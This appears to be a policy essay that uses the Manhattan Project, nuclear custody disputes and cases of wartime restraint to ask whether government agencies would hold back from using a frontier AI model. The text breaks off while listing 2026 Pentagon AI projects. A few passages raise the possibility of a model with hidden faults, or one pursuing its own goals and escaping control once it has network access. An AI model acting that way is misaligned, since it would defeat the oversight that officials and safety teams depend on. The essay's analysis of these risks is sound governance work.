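Many scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Bayesian Investor's *The Manhattan Project* (2022) observes that the project began with little evidence of a race, and that it gradually became clear Germany was making no serious effort. Joseph Rotblat was a Polish-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He left at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany was not seriously pursuing one. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for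 reasons of conscience. He later recalled that colleagues who shared his doubts stayed, mostly out of scientific curiosity. Others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might, after "mature consideration", use the bomb against Japan. In the memoir extracts in Isegoria's *American strategy was based upon the assumption* (2025), Groves insists that the decision to make an all-out effort had always rested on using the bomb to end the war. He recalls no serious suggestion that the United States might not use it until after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson asked whether the surrender changed the plans for Japan.

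Germany, the project's original rival, surrendered in 1945, but the project did not slow down. This suggests that a state AI project might not slow down after beating China, though the evidence is weak because the United States was still fighting Japan. Groves had also regarded the Soviet Union as a future enemy almost from the start, so the project already had another rival when Germany surrendered.

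### What the committees recommended

Groves set up the Target Committee, which chose the cities and took it for granted that the government would use the bomb. Its two-day meeting in May 1945 ended in the office of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. According to the minutes quoted in Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015), the physicist Joyce Stearns put Kyoto first, followed by Hiroshima, Yokohama and Kokura. These were large urban areas that the blast could damage effectively and that were unlikely to be bombed before August. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes the committee as also wanting the first use to be "sufficiently spectacular" for the world to recognize the weapon's importance.

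The Interim Committee, which advised the president through Secretary of War Henry Stimson, considered how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war. According to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945), the committee recommended on June 21 using the bomb "at the earliest opportunity" and without warning. The target was to be a military installation or war plant with homes or other vulnerable buildings around it.

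The main dissent came from the project's Chicago laboratory. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government in *The Franck Report* on June 11 not to use the bomb against Japan. They wanted the government to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited area first and to seek international control. Stearns, one of the seven signers, had read out the list of targets a month earlier.

Their argument is an early version of the claim that using a capability shortens a lead. If an arms race was inevitable, they wrote, "we have all reason to delay its beginning as long as possible", because the delay would lengthen the American head start (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The committee's scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, disagreed, concluding that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

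Events partly bore out the Franck Report. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a crash program to build a bomb. But Soviet spies had already reported on the American project, and a public demonstration would also have revealed the bomb's power. The Franck Report argued that if the government considered international control out of reach, it might gain more by forgoing even an early demonstration, so that other countries had to guess whether the bomb worked. But Soviet spying would have reduced the guesswork.

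Groves dismissed the dissent, telling Freed that the Chicago scientists had largely finished their part of the work and so had time for "academic discussions". He may have been right about the timing. The Chicago scientists were free to think about consequences, while those at Los Alamos were still trying to make the bomb work. A safety team that shares the project's deadlines may also have too little time to think about consequences. According to Kuznick, the warnings reached Truman's closest advisers, if not Truman himself.

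### Did the money already spent matter?

In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the home-front economy for Roosevelt and became Truman's secretary of state, warned Roosevelt that spending on the bomb was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that a failure would bring relentless investigation. Because he feared the bomb might not work, he proposed a review by outside scientists, which could have led the government to cut its losses. The physicist Leo Szilard, who signed the Franck Report, later recalled Byrnes asking in May how Congress would ever fund atomic research without results to show for the money already spent. Szilard's account would be much better evidence of pressure to use the bomb, but it is the recollection of someone who opposed its use.

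Groves also felt pressure from the spending. He writes in his memoir that as the project spent more money and effort, the government became "increasingly committed to the ultimate use of the bomb". In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein advises heavy skepticism about Groves's later recollections, which he calls "self-justifying to a fault". This admission deserves more trust than most because it did not help Groves convince readers that the bomb's purpose was to save lives.

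President Truman showed less concern, although he had made his name in the Senate by investigating waste in military spending. Wellerstein notes that when Groves and Stimson gave him his first full briefing on April 25, Groves was relieved that Truman did not seem to mind the cost.

Sunk costs matter most in close decisions, and in 1945 the people in charge did not think using the bomb was a close decision. They expected it to shorten the war, and as Bernstein (1995) points out in *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered*, they had few profound questions beforehand about using it. They would very probably have used the bomb even if it had cost only $100 million. The spending may have mattered more earlier, by making it harder to stop the project once Germany was no longer a reason to continue it, and by giving Groves a personal reason to keep alternatives from the president.

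### How historians rank the motives

Historians disagree about why the United States used the bomb. Walker's *The Decision to Use the Bomb* surveyed the debate in 1990. Gar Alperovitz started the modern argument in 1965 by claiming that Truman used the bomb mainly to impress the Soviet Union, and knew he did not need it to defeat Japan. Most historians rejected the claim that impressing the Soviet Union was Truman's main motive, but accepted that he was thinking about the Soviet Union.

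| Historian | Main explanation | Truman's room to choose otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Alperovitz | Impressing the Soviet Union | Wide, since Japan's situation had changed |
| Sherwin | Ending the war quickly; diplomatic leverage came second | Leaders never reconsidered their assumption that they would use it |
| Bernstein | Ending the war and saving American lives; Soviet concessions were "a bonus" | Narrow, because of Roosevelt's legacy |
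| Sigal | The aims of Groves and other commanders | In practice, he could only stop it |
| Walker | Ending the war first, diplomacy second | Alternatives existed, but nothing weighed enough to deter him |
| Wellerstein | Momentum, with several motives contributing | He barely made a decision at all |

Truman's papers support more than one of these views. After Stalin promised that he would enter the war in mid-August, Truman wrote in his diary that this would finish Japan, which suggests he didn't think he needed the bomb. The next day he told his wife that the war would now end a year sooner, as though he had expected a long one.

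The argument about saving lives is also muddled. After the war, Truman and others said that an invasion could have killed half a million Americans. Bernstein found that wartime planners' worst estimate was 46,000 deaths, and Rufus Miles put the figure at no more than 20,000. Even those numbers would have given a president who expected an invasion a strong reason to use the bomb. Walker reported a consensus that the United States could have ended the war fairly soon without the bomb or an invasion, but historians have since reopened that question.

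Momentum is the most relevant factor here, because it would also affect a state project whose leaders had quite different motives. Groves called Truman's decision "one of noninterference", meaning that the president chose not to upset existing plans. In *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, Anders (1988) struggled to find a clear record of presidential approval even for the test. The review *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* describes the project as "essentially self-sustaining" by the time Truman inherited it. Truman himself emphatically claimed the decision as his own, and in a speech he drafted in December 1945 he called it "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make".

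Sherwin and Bernstein attribute the momentum toward using the bomb to an assumption that nobody questioned, while Sigal attributes it to an organization that wanted the bomb it had built to be used. Someone with authority might overturn an assumption by asking for a review, but an organization can keep that review from happening. Walker thinks Sigal's account doesn't explain why Truman and his advisers didn't take more control, which is a fair criticism, since nothing prevented them.

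### Who pushed for use

In 1945 most of the armed services did not know the bomb existed, so they could not have pressed for it. Early that year Groves, the head of the project, told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, that it was time to plan the operation, and asked for two staff officers to do it. Marshall asked whether Groves could do it himself. Groves then appointed the Target Committee, told it what he wanted and approved its recommendations in advance, so he effectively planned the use of the bomb his own project was building.

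The Joint Chiefs of Staff never formally considered the operation. Groves cites secrecy and the skepticism of Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, as reasons. Leahy told Groves that nothing extraordinary would come of the project, because no weapon developed during a war had ever decided that war. Theories of military innovation predict this sort of reluctance, but it had no effect because the project did not need Leahy's approval.

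After the war some senior officers said they had opposed using the bomb. Alperovitz relies on Leahy, General Dwight Eisenhower and Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, who he says told Truman that it was unnecessary. Bernstein has argued that Eisenhower raised no such objection at the time, and the doubt Groves remembers Leahy expressing was about whether the bomb would work. Bard's dissent is the best documented, because he asked in writing in June 1945 for Japan to be given a few days' warning, but he was a civilian. The later statements are weak evidence that the services resisted using the bomb, but they make it hard to argue that the services demanded it.

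Civilians could overrule Groves when they wanted to. Stimson knew Kyoto's history and refused to let Groves bomb the city. Groves asked him to reconsider at least half a dozen times, and tried again by cable while Stimson was with Truman at the Potsdam Conference in Germany. Stimson refused every time, and Truman backed him. But this dispute was only about where to drop the bomb, and Hiroshima took Kyoto's place.

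Truman may not have understood even that. On July 25 he wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one". Most scholars doubt that he believed this, but Wellerstein argues that he did, because Stimson's contrast between the two cities misled him. Truman's first briefing had covered a 23-page report on the whole project in 45 minutes. If Wellerstein is right, a president could approve an operation in good faith while misunderstanding what it was.

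After the first attacks, a group of generals that included Groves wanted to increase the pressure to use the next bomb. On August 10 Groves told Marshall that the next plutonium core would be ready ahead of schedule and that the Army could use it within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". The same day Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The military obeyed, although the war was still going on. Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, although he had been doing all he could to get the next bomb ready.

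In a state project, the person most like Groves would be the project's own director, whose reputation would depend on results. That pressure would remain even if the project kept its customer agencies at a distance.

### The fight over custody

After the war the armed services asked for custody of the bomb, meaning physical possession as distinct from authority to order its use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians, but allowed the president to transfer weapons to the military. The AEC took over the stockpile at the end of that year. Truman was shocked when AEC chairman David Lilienthal briefed him in April 1947. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) reports that the country then had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no team able to assemble them.

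In November 1947 the committee that linked the military to the AEC asked for "actual custody of the completed weapons", so that the forces would be ready to use them at any time. The committee had sought support from Army and Navy leaders, but only the Navy had backed the request. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, objected that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. He also thought that regular inspection by experts would lead to better designs.

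The services united as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. On July 21, 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked Truman to give the military custody of the entire stockpile. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause confusion in a surprise attack and that soldiers needed to handle a weapon before they used it. He added that the military could spread the bombs among bases for faster delivery, and that its experience would improve later designs (Wellerstein, 2025). Lilienthal replied that the AEC had the expertise, and that the deeper question was whether civilians or soldiers should control such a weapon.

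Truman told the group that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Army Secretary Kenneth Royall then complained that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy was going to weapons, and "if we aren't going to use them, that doesn't make any sense." This sunk-cost argument came from the head of a customer agency, although the experiments discussed earlier suggest it would come from whoever had approved the spending. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused the group's request.

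Truman's written reply cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the world situation. According to Forrestal, Truman had also said that he might reconsider after the autumn elections. Although he had refused to give the military custody of the bomb, he told military leaders that September that he prayed he would never have to decide to use it, but that nobody should doubt he would do so if necessary. He also tacitly approved a policy paper that reserved that decision for the president.

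Meanwhile, military staff were taking over the work. By 1950 about 1,500 trained military personnel were inspecting and maintaining the stockpile, and one storage site had about 500 military personnel and 11 AEC employees. Bradbury's technical objection was reasonable in 1948, but it weakened as the military trained more people. The argument for civilian control lasted longer because it did not depend on the military's competence. A safety team that withholds a model from an agency because the agency lacks trained users should expect that objection to weaken as the agency trains them.

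### The transfers

The first bombs transferred to the military lacked their nuclear cores and could not produce a nuclear explosion. In June 1950 Truman gave the services 90 of these assemblies for training. After the Korean War began that month, he let them store others in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The military said this would shorten the time to a first strike and reduce the need for scarce transport planes. Eleven were on the carrier when it sailed for the Mediterranean in September.

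In April 1951 Truman approved the first transfer of nuclear cores to the military outside short exercises. The Air Force took nine cores to Guam in June; the stockpile held roughly 440 weapons at the end of that year. The official reason was national defense, but Truman was also about to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea. Wellerstein, as Ross summarizes him, sees the transfer as part of an unspoken bargain with the military chiefs, signaling Truman's support for the military. The AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, discovered the request for himself and telephoned the White House, where he learned that the president had already decided.

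The Joint Chiefs did not always ask for as much as they could get. Around this time the AEC joined a proposal to give them enough cores for all the non-nuclear assemblies already overseas, but the Chiefs rejected it as "untimely". Two years later they asked for much the same thing.

| Date | What the military received or requested | Reason the military gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | Entire stockpile | Readiness, familiarity, dispersal, better designs | Truman refused |
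| June 1950 | 90 assemblies without cores | Training | Approved |
| Summer 1950 | Assemblies without cores for Britain, Guam and a carrier | Faster first strikes, less air transport | Approved |
| April 1951 | Nine cores for Guam | Readiness in wartime | Approved |
| September 1952 | Custody of all weapons abroad and some at home | Flexibility and readiness | Approved in principle |
| June 1953 | Cores to match assemblies on carriers and in places under sole US control | Readiness and flexibility | Eisenhower approved |

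Truman was still bargaining in 1952, when the Joint Chiefs wanted to store more assemblies abroad. He worried about unstable host countries, and replied that the services already had enough if they could fly weapons to a target as quickly as they had claimed. The Joint Chiefs answered that war would disrupt communications and transport, so complete weapons had to be near the forces that would use them. That year the Defense Department also prepared a plan to take over the whole stockpile, but shelved it after consulting the State Department and the AEC.

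Under Eisenhower the transfers became routine. In June 1953 he authorized the transfer of up to one core for each assembly already in place. Censors have removed the exact number from the published history. In 1954 complete bombs went to Britain and Morocco. By then the United States had about 1,700 weapons, and the Defense Department had argued that managing such a large stockpile required "business-like methods". The department gained full custody of all dispersed weapons in 1959.

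The military therefore got most of what it had asked for in 1948, but only after more than a decade, a Soviet bomb and a war in Korea. A three-year refusal would be enough for a state project with a lead of one to three years, though not for people who want to keep a weapon in civilian hands forever. The transfers also did not lead any president to order another atomic attack.

### What carries over to AI

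The planning for the bomb's use is probably the part of this history that applies best to AI. Groves's staff chose cities two months before anybody knew the plutonium bomb worked, and crews practiced landing with dummy bombs. When the bombs were ready, holding back would have meant interrupting an operation already under way. If intelligence agencies plan missions for a model that is still in training, its developers will be in much the same position when training ends. This kind of pressure would show up in plans and staffing before anyone made a formal request.

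Groves says that the United States was losing about 250 men a day in the Pacific, and that he could not imagine explaining to their families why the government had left a finished weapon unused. A state AI project in peacetime would face no comparable pressure, although an agency that expected a cyberattack any day might make a similar argument. Truman's refusal in 1948 to give the military custody of the bomb is therefore a better precedent for a tense peace than the bombing of Hiroshima.

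A bomb is also only a weapon, and each one works once. Using it required a crew, a target and an order, so a president had a chance to refuse. The same AI model can translate intercepted messages and search for software flaws, and each use is too small to send to the White House for approval. Custody of a model is also harder to track because an agency with one copy can make more, whereas Truman could give the Air Force nine bomb cores and know that it had nine.

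The bomb's builders also had no equivalent of unfinished alignment work. They worried that the bomb might fizzle, and the Trinity test immediately showed that the plutonium design worked. An AI model could perform a mission perfectly and still have a hidden fault that would matter later, so the leaders of an AI project would learn much less from a successful trial.

Lastly, everyone could see what the bomb had done. Truman approved the attacks with a poor idea of what they would do, and took personal control once he learned how many people they had killed. When an agency breaks into a foreign network, the victim may not notice for months, and the president may hear only that the operation went well. A leader who had approved too much would not see the kind of visible destruction that made Truman step in.

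## Cases in which armed services and spy agencies held back

Truman's refusal to hand over the bomb was one of many occasions when a government had a powerful capability and didn't use it, or used it much less than it could have. These cases are the best evidence against the objection, but a case in which a service didn't want a weapon is a different kind of evidence from one in which a president denied a weapon to a service that wanted it.

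### Ultra

Ultra was valuable only as long as the Germans trusted the ciphers that the British had broken, so British intelligence limited who saw it and how they could use it. Special Liaison Units, small teams attached to field headquarters, showed the messages to a short list of commanders. A commander who wanted to act on a message needed a cover story that would give the enemy another explanation for how the British had found out. Before attacking a supply convoy on its way to North Africa, the British would send an aircraft to fly where the convoy's crews could see it. Once, when there was no time for this, they reportedly sent congratulations to an imaginary spy in Naples, in a cipher they expected the Germans to read.

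In 1943 the US Navy wanted to use decrypted German messages to hunt the submarines that refueled U-boats at sea. The British Admiralty objected that too many sinkings at remote meeting points would show the Germans that their ciphers had been broken. The Americans went ahead, and the Germans kept trusting the ciphers.

The rationing applied only to actions the enemy might notice. By early 1945, about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, and they deciphered as much as they could.

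Winston Churchill thought London was the target on the night of November 14, 1940, when German bombers destroyed Coventry. In the most famous story about Ultra, he knew the target was Coventry and let the bombing happen because evacuating the city would have exposed the source. *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) traces that story to three books from the 1970s that contradict one another. One says that Churchill knew the target two days ahead, and another says a few hours. F. W. Winterbotham, who wrote the earliest book entirely from memory, claimed to have telephoned Downing Street at three on the afternoon of the raid with a message naming Coventry. R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist who received the same messages, said there was no such message. Churchill was leaving for the country when he read the latest reports. He turned his car around,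 sent female staff home before dark and waited on the Air Ministry roof for a raid on London.

McIver was writing for a magazine devoted to Churchill's memory, but an official note from the time supports him on the main point. The note, in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water”*, shows that the Air Staff responded to the warnings with a plan to bomb German airfields and radio beam transmitters and to concentrate night fighters against the raid, and issued the orders at 3 a.m. on November 14. The note also records that a German prisoner had named Coventry and Birmingham as targets, but the Air Ministry thought he meant a different raid. If it had connected his statement to this one, it could have warned Coventry without endangering Ultra by citing the prisoner as its source.

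### Poison gas

Britain and Germany both entered the Second World War with poison gas and plans for using it, but neither used it against the other. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) attributes this restraint to organizational culture, a service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. British Army officers remembered gas from the First World War as a technical nuisance that had brought civilian chemists onto the battlefield. German generals wanted fast encirclements, but gas slowed troops down and clogged supply lines.

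Both sides passed up excuses to start a gas war. When Polish defenders used mustard gas at the Jaslo bridge in 1939, the Germans assumed that the Polish high command hadn't ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident for propaganda. In 1943 German bombs hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Some 1,000 civilians died, along with soldiers, and the Allies covered it up. By contrast, when twelve German bombers strayed over London in August 1940 and killed four people, Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The RAF had built itself around bombing enemy cities and had been lobbying for permission since the invasion of France.

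Some British leaders wanted to use gas during the Second World War. General John Dill proposed using it on the beaches in June 1940, when Britain expected an invasion. In 1942 Air Marshal Hugh Dowding wrote an article recommending mustard gas attacks on Germany, but the Chiefs of Staff made him take the recommendation out. In July 1944, after German flying bombs began hitting London, Churchill wanted to use gas and asked the Chiefs to consider it. They talked him out of it, and the RAF was especially unwilling to give up space in its bombers for gas.

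Fear of retaliation is the obvious alternative explanation. Legro's best evidence against it comes from Asia. In 1942 the British ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China, partly because India was vulnerable to gas attacks. The Chiefs still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, even though India was no longer at risk. But fear clearly mattered too. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, says that fear of retaliation significantly influenced the German armed forces, and that Germany was also short of raw materials and deliverable supplies of its latest gases.

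Legro tested four theories on seven wartime episodes involving submarines, bombing and gas. Organizational culture correctly predicted all seven, while the traditional theory, that every military favors escalation, correctly predicted three. The result is impressive, but all seven episodes come from two countries in one war, and Legro had to judge each service's culture already knowing what it had done. If Legro is right, the theory is only partly reassuring for a state project, because a service whose culture suits a capability will press for it, as the RAF did.

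### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s the US Army had filled bomblets and spray tanks with anthrax, tularemia and other agents. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the program had just come to fruition after 25 years when President Richard Nixon ended it in November 1969. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive program, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to drop it. Nixon's advisers doubted that anyone could control the spread of a disease, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that an American program would teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

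The United States' decision to give up biological weapons is a clear case of a leader ignoring sunk costs. It was also a fairly easy decision, since the country had little use for them. The Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, did not show the same restraint. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own program.

### Nuclear weapons after 1945

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Tannenwald partly credits a taboo, a shared belief that using one would be wrong, which grew stronger over time.

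The Korean War is the most useful case because the Soviet Union had little ability to hit the United States. When China entered the war in late 1950 and American forces faced disaster, General Douglas MacArthur and some weapons specialists wanted to use atomic bombs. General K. D. Nichols, one of the specialists, lobbied the Joint Chiefs and found them "lukewarm". The Chiefs thought the stockpile was too small to use up in Asia, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. State Department officials warned about world opinion, and the British prime minister rushed to Washington after Truman let slip that the bomb was under consideration. Truman later said he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

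Under Eisenhower the positions reversed. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to destroy what Eisenhower called the "tabu" on using atomic weapons, while his military advisers doubted that the weapons would be much use inside Korea. The Joint Chiefs were keener on using them outside Korea. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for attacking China if peace talks failed, using mustard gas to drive soldiers into the open and then atomic weapons to kill them. China agreed to terms a few weeks later. Nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan, so this is weak evidence of restraint.

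The taboo against using nuclear weapons was stronger during the Vietnam War. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, described to State Department planners a hypothetical weapon whose nuclear explosion would have only conventional effects on the target. They still opposed it unanimously. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study using nuclear weapons to defend the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but Washington shut the group down for fear of a leak.

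Several US officials argued that the money spent on nuclear weapons was a reason to be willing to use them, but none of them got the weapons used. Army Secretary Royall made a similar argument to Truman in 1948. In March 1953, Dulles said the government should try to change world opinion, especially since it was "spending such vast sums" on weapons it couldn't use. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the same complaint that August. During the Vietnam War, the Chiefs remarked that possible use was why "we spend billions to have them".

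War on the Rocks gives the simplest alternative to the taboo explanation: leaders held back because a nuclear attack would clearly bring nuclear retaliation. That fits the superpowers well from the late 1950s on, but it fits Korea badly. Practical obstacles are a better rival explanation, and one of the alternatives listed in a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Tannenwald's later book. In Korea, only B-29 bombers could have delivered the weapons, and a 1951 exercise showed how hard it was to find enemy troops in time to hit them. Tannenwald replies that reluctance to use the bomb may itself have delayed preparations for using it. This is plausible, but it counts evidence for the rival theory as evidence for the taboo, which makes the taboo very hard to refute.

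Recent surveys suggest that the public feels less strongly than Cohen's audience did. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) describes an experiment in which Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda and found that moral norms constrained them only weakly. Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the experiment with changes and found that norms against attacking civilians had a significant effect. Goddard and Larkin warn that precise, low-yield weapons could make nuclear use more acceptable because they might kill fewer civilians.

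### Missiles and the armed Predator

An armed service sometimes holds back by failing to build or adopt a weapon, for reasons that theories of military innovation would predict. In 1947 the US Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force that year, canceled its intercontinental ballistic missile project and kept spending on bombers. Work resumed slowly in 1951. It became urgent only after Trevor Gardner, a civilian official, set up a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann, which recommended a crash program in 1954. The political scientist Edmund Beard later argued that the Air Force's attachment to bombers had delayed the missile by years. But early atomic warheads were heavy, and early missiles were too inaccurate to be useful. Much lighter hydrogen bombs solved both problems at about the time the Air Force changed its mind.

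Drones had a similar history. The Air Force flew thousands of reconnaissance drone missions during the Vietnam War and test-fired missiles from drones in the early 1970s, then largely lost interest. As late as 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that getting more surveillance drones to Iraq and Afghanistan was like "pulling teeth".

The dispute over the Predator more closely resembles the situation of a state project because the weapon existed and there was an urgent mission for it. In the autumn of 2000 the CIA flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan, and one probably filmed Osama bin Laden. John Jumper, an Air Force general, was already having the drone armed, and it fired missiles successfully in tests in early 2001. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wanted it in Afghanistan as soon as possible. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the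 CIA and the Defense Department argued over who should pay for it and who should give the order to fire. George Tenet, the CIA director, doubted that the head of an intelligence agency should operate an armed aircraft. Senior officials met on September 4, 2001, and concluded that the weapon was needed but not ready.

On October 7, less than four weeks after the September 11 attacks, the CIA was flying an armed Predator over Afghanistan. Officials had settled in days the questions of law, money and command that had delayed it for months. Anyone who counts on an agency's reluctance as a way to protect a state project's lead should expect that reluctance to last only until the first disaster.

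### Cyberattacks on Iraq and Libya

In 2003 the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies planned a cyberattack to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the invasion of Iraq. "We knew we could pull it off", a former Pentagon official said in *Halted ’03 Iraq Plan Illustrates U.S. Fear of Cyberwar Risk* (Markoff and Shanker, 2009). The Bush administration never approved the attack because officials feared that the damage would spread to banks in the Middle East and Europe, and perhaps the United States.

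Before the air campaign in Libya in March 2011, officials in the Obama administration intensely debated whether to hack the networks that connected Libya's radars to its missile batteries. Schmitt and Shanker (2011) report in *U.S. Debated Cyberwarfare in Attack Plan on Libya* that officials and even some military officers feared setting a precedent for Russia and China, doubted that they could mount the attack on such short notice, and could not agree on whether the president had to inform Congress. Nakashima (2011) reports in *U.S. cyberweapons had been considered to disrupt Gaddafi’s air defenses* that the debate never reached the White House and ended when it became clear that there wasn't enough time. A defense official told AFP, in *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war* (2011), that the government was never close to "pulling the trigger".

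Lack of time probably explains the U.S. decision not to use cyberattacks against Libya's radars better than fear of setting a precedent does. Brookings' *Quick Thoughts on the U.S. Government's Refusal to Use Cyberattacks in Libya* points out that Stuxnet and several other attacks had already set the precedent. Aircraft and missiles destroyed the radars instead. An AI model that could prepare a cyberattack in a day would have removed the main obstacle.

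### Why they held back

| Case | Who wanted use | Who held back | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra, 1940–45 | Commanders, the US Navy | British intelligence, the Admiralty | Protecting a source |
| Gas, Britain, 1944 | Churchill | Chiefs of Staff | Poor fit, doubt about its value, retaliation |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Joint Chiefs, who wanted to keep the option | Nixon, Laird | Doubt about control and value, moral objections |
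| Korea, 1950–51 | MacArthur, weapons specialists | Truman, Joint Chiefs | Moral and political objections, doubt about its value |
| Korea, 1953 | Eisenhower, Dulles | Joint Chiefs, inside Korea only | Doubt about its value, world opinion |
| Long-range missiles, 1947–54 | Civilian officials, some officers | Air Force leaders | Poor fit, technical doubt |
| Armed Predator, 2001 | Clarke, Jumper | CIA leaders, Defense Department | Poor fit, legal doubt, readiness |
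| Iraqi banks, 2003 | Pentagon and intelligence planners | Bush administration | Doubt about control |
| Libyan air defenses, 2011 | Some Pentagon officials | Other officials and officers | Lack of time, precedent, legal doubt |

Churchill, Eisenhower and Clarke were all more eager to act than the armed services and spy agencies that would have had to do the work. This counts against the part of the objection that blames agencies, but a safety team would have just as much trouble resisting a president as an agency.

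The people who held back also usually had another way to do the job. The RAF had high explosives, Nixon had nuclear weapons and the commanders in Libya had bombs. Holding back is much easier when there is a substitute. But an intelligence agency with millions of untranslated messages has no good substitute for a model that can read them.

### Which reasons would apply to an AI model

An agency would have a strong reason to protect its source if that source were a model that finds software flaws. But as with Ultra, this would limit how the agency used the flaws, not how heavily it ran the model. Secrecy might even make things worse for the safety team if the agency refused to tell it how the model had behaved on missions.

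Fear of retaliation would discourage attacks on power grids or military command systems but would do little to discourage espionage, because the major powers already spy on one another constantly and expect to be spied on.

Combat commanders should be slower to use a frontier model if it fits poorly with their service's identity, but this should not slow signals intelligence agencies and cyber units. On Legro's theory, those organizations should treat the model roughly as the RAF treated bombing, including by overestimating the results. RAF intelligence reported that bombing had large effects on German morale, with little objective evidence.

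Doubt that the capability works would be strong at first but would fade quickly in intelligence work, where feedback is fast. Doubt that it can be controlled lasts longer. The officials who stopped the attack on Iraqi banks believed it would work but feared it might then spread, and Nixon's advisers had a similar worry about germs. A safety team has the same kind of worry about a model that might pursue its own goals once it has access to real networks. This is probably the best argument the team could make to an agency, since officials have acted on it before. To use it, though, the team would have to describe a specific way the model could escape control, as critics of the bank attack could.

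Moral objections look least likely to stop agencies from using a superior AI capability. The nuclear taboo grew out of the horror of Hiroshima, and using a model to sort intercepts produces no comparable horror. Legal objections could matter more, but they can disappear quickly, as Tenet's doubts did in 2001.

### The cases nobody knows about

These cases are not a random sample. Historians write about gas and nuclear weapons because the weapons are terrible and it is surprising that they went unused. They have less reason to write about a codebreaking machine that an agency used as soon as it arrived. Tannenwald also notes that the causes of events that didn't happen are notoriously difficult to establish. A capability can go unused simply because nobody needed it.

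Secrecy hides both restraint and use. The plan to attack Iraqi banks became public six years later. Nitro Zeus, the plan for a cyberattack on Iran, became public in 2016 through a documentary and officials who spoke to reporters, according to Reuters' *U.S. planned major cyber attack on Iran if diplomacy failed* (2016). In a case of use, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA in May 2007 to attack the phones and computers of insurgents in Iraq, which Nextgov's *The cyberwar plan, not just a defensive game* (2009) reported more than two years later. There are presumably other cases of both kinds that nobody has leaked.

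If cases of restraint and cases of use leak at different rates, the known cases could give a misleading estimate of how often agencies hold back. Suppose agencies had 100 secret capabilities, used 80 and held back 20. If the public learned of half the cases of restraint and one in eight of the uses, it would know of 10 of each and conclude that agencies hold back half the time. If it instead learned of a tenth of the cases of restraint and half of the uses, it would know of 2 cases of restraint and 40 of use, and conclude that agencies almost never hold back.

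The first error seems more likely for intelligence work. Officials have reason to talk about attacks they responsibly called off, while a successful spying operation stays secret as long as it keeps working. Britain kept Ultra secret for almost thirty years after the war, so a historian making a list like this in 1970 would probably have left it out.

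## What the Pentagon's AI directives order

The Pentagon's main AI orders of 2026 are public except for their classified annexes. They are good evidence of what political leaders want but weaker evidence of what the armed services want, since leaders rarely have to order people to do what they are already eager to do.

### The January memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, sent it to its senior leaders and commanders. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and set up seven "pace-setting projects" toward that goal. Several use AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

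| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
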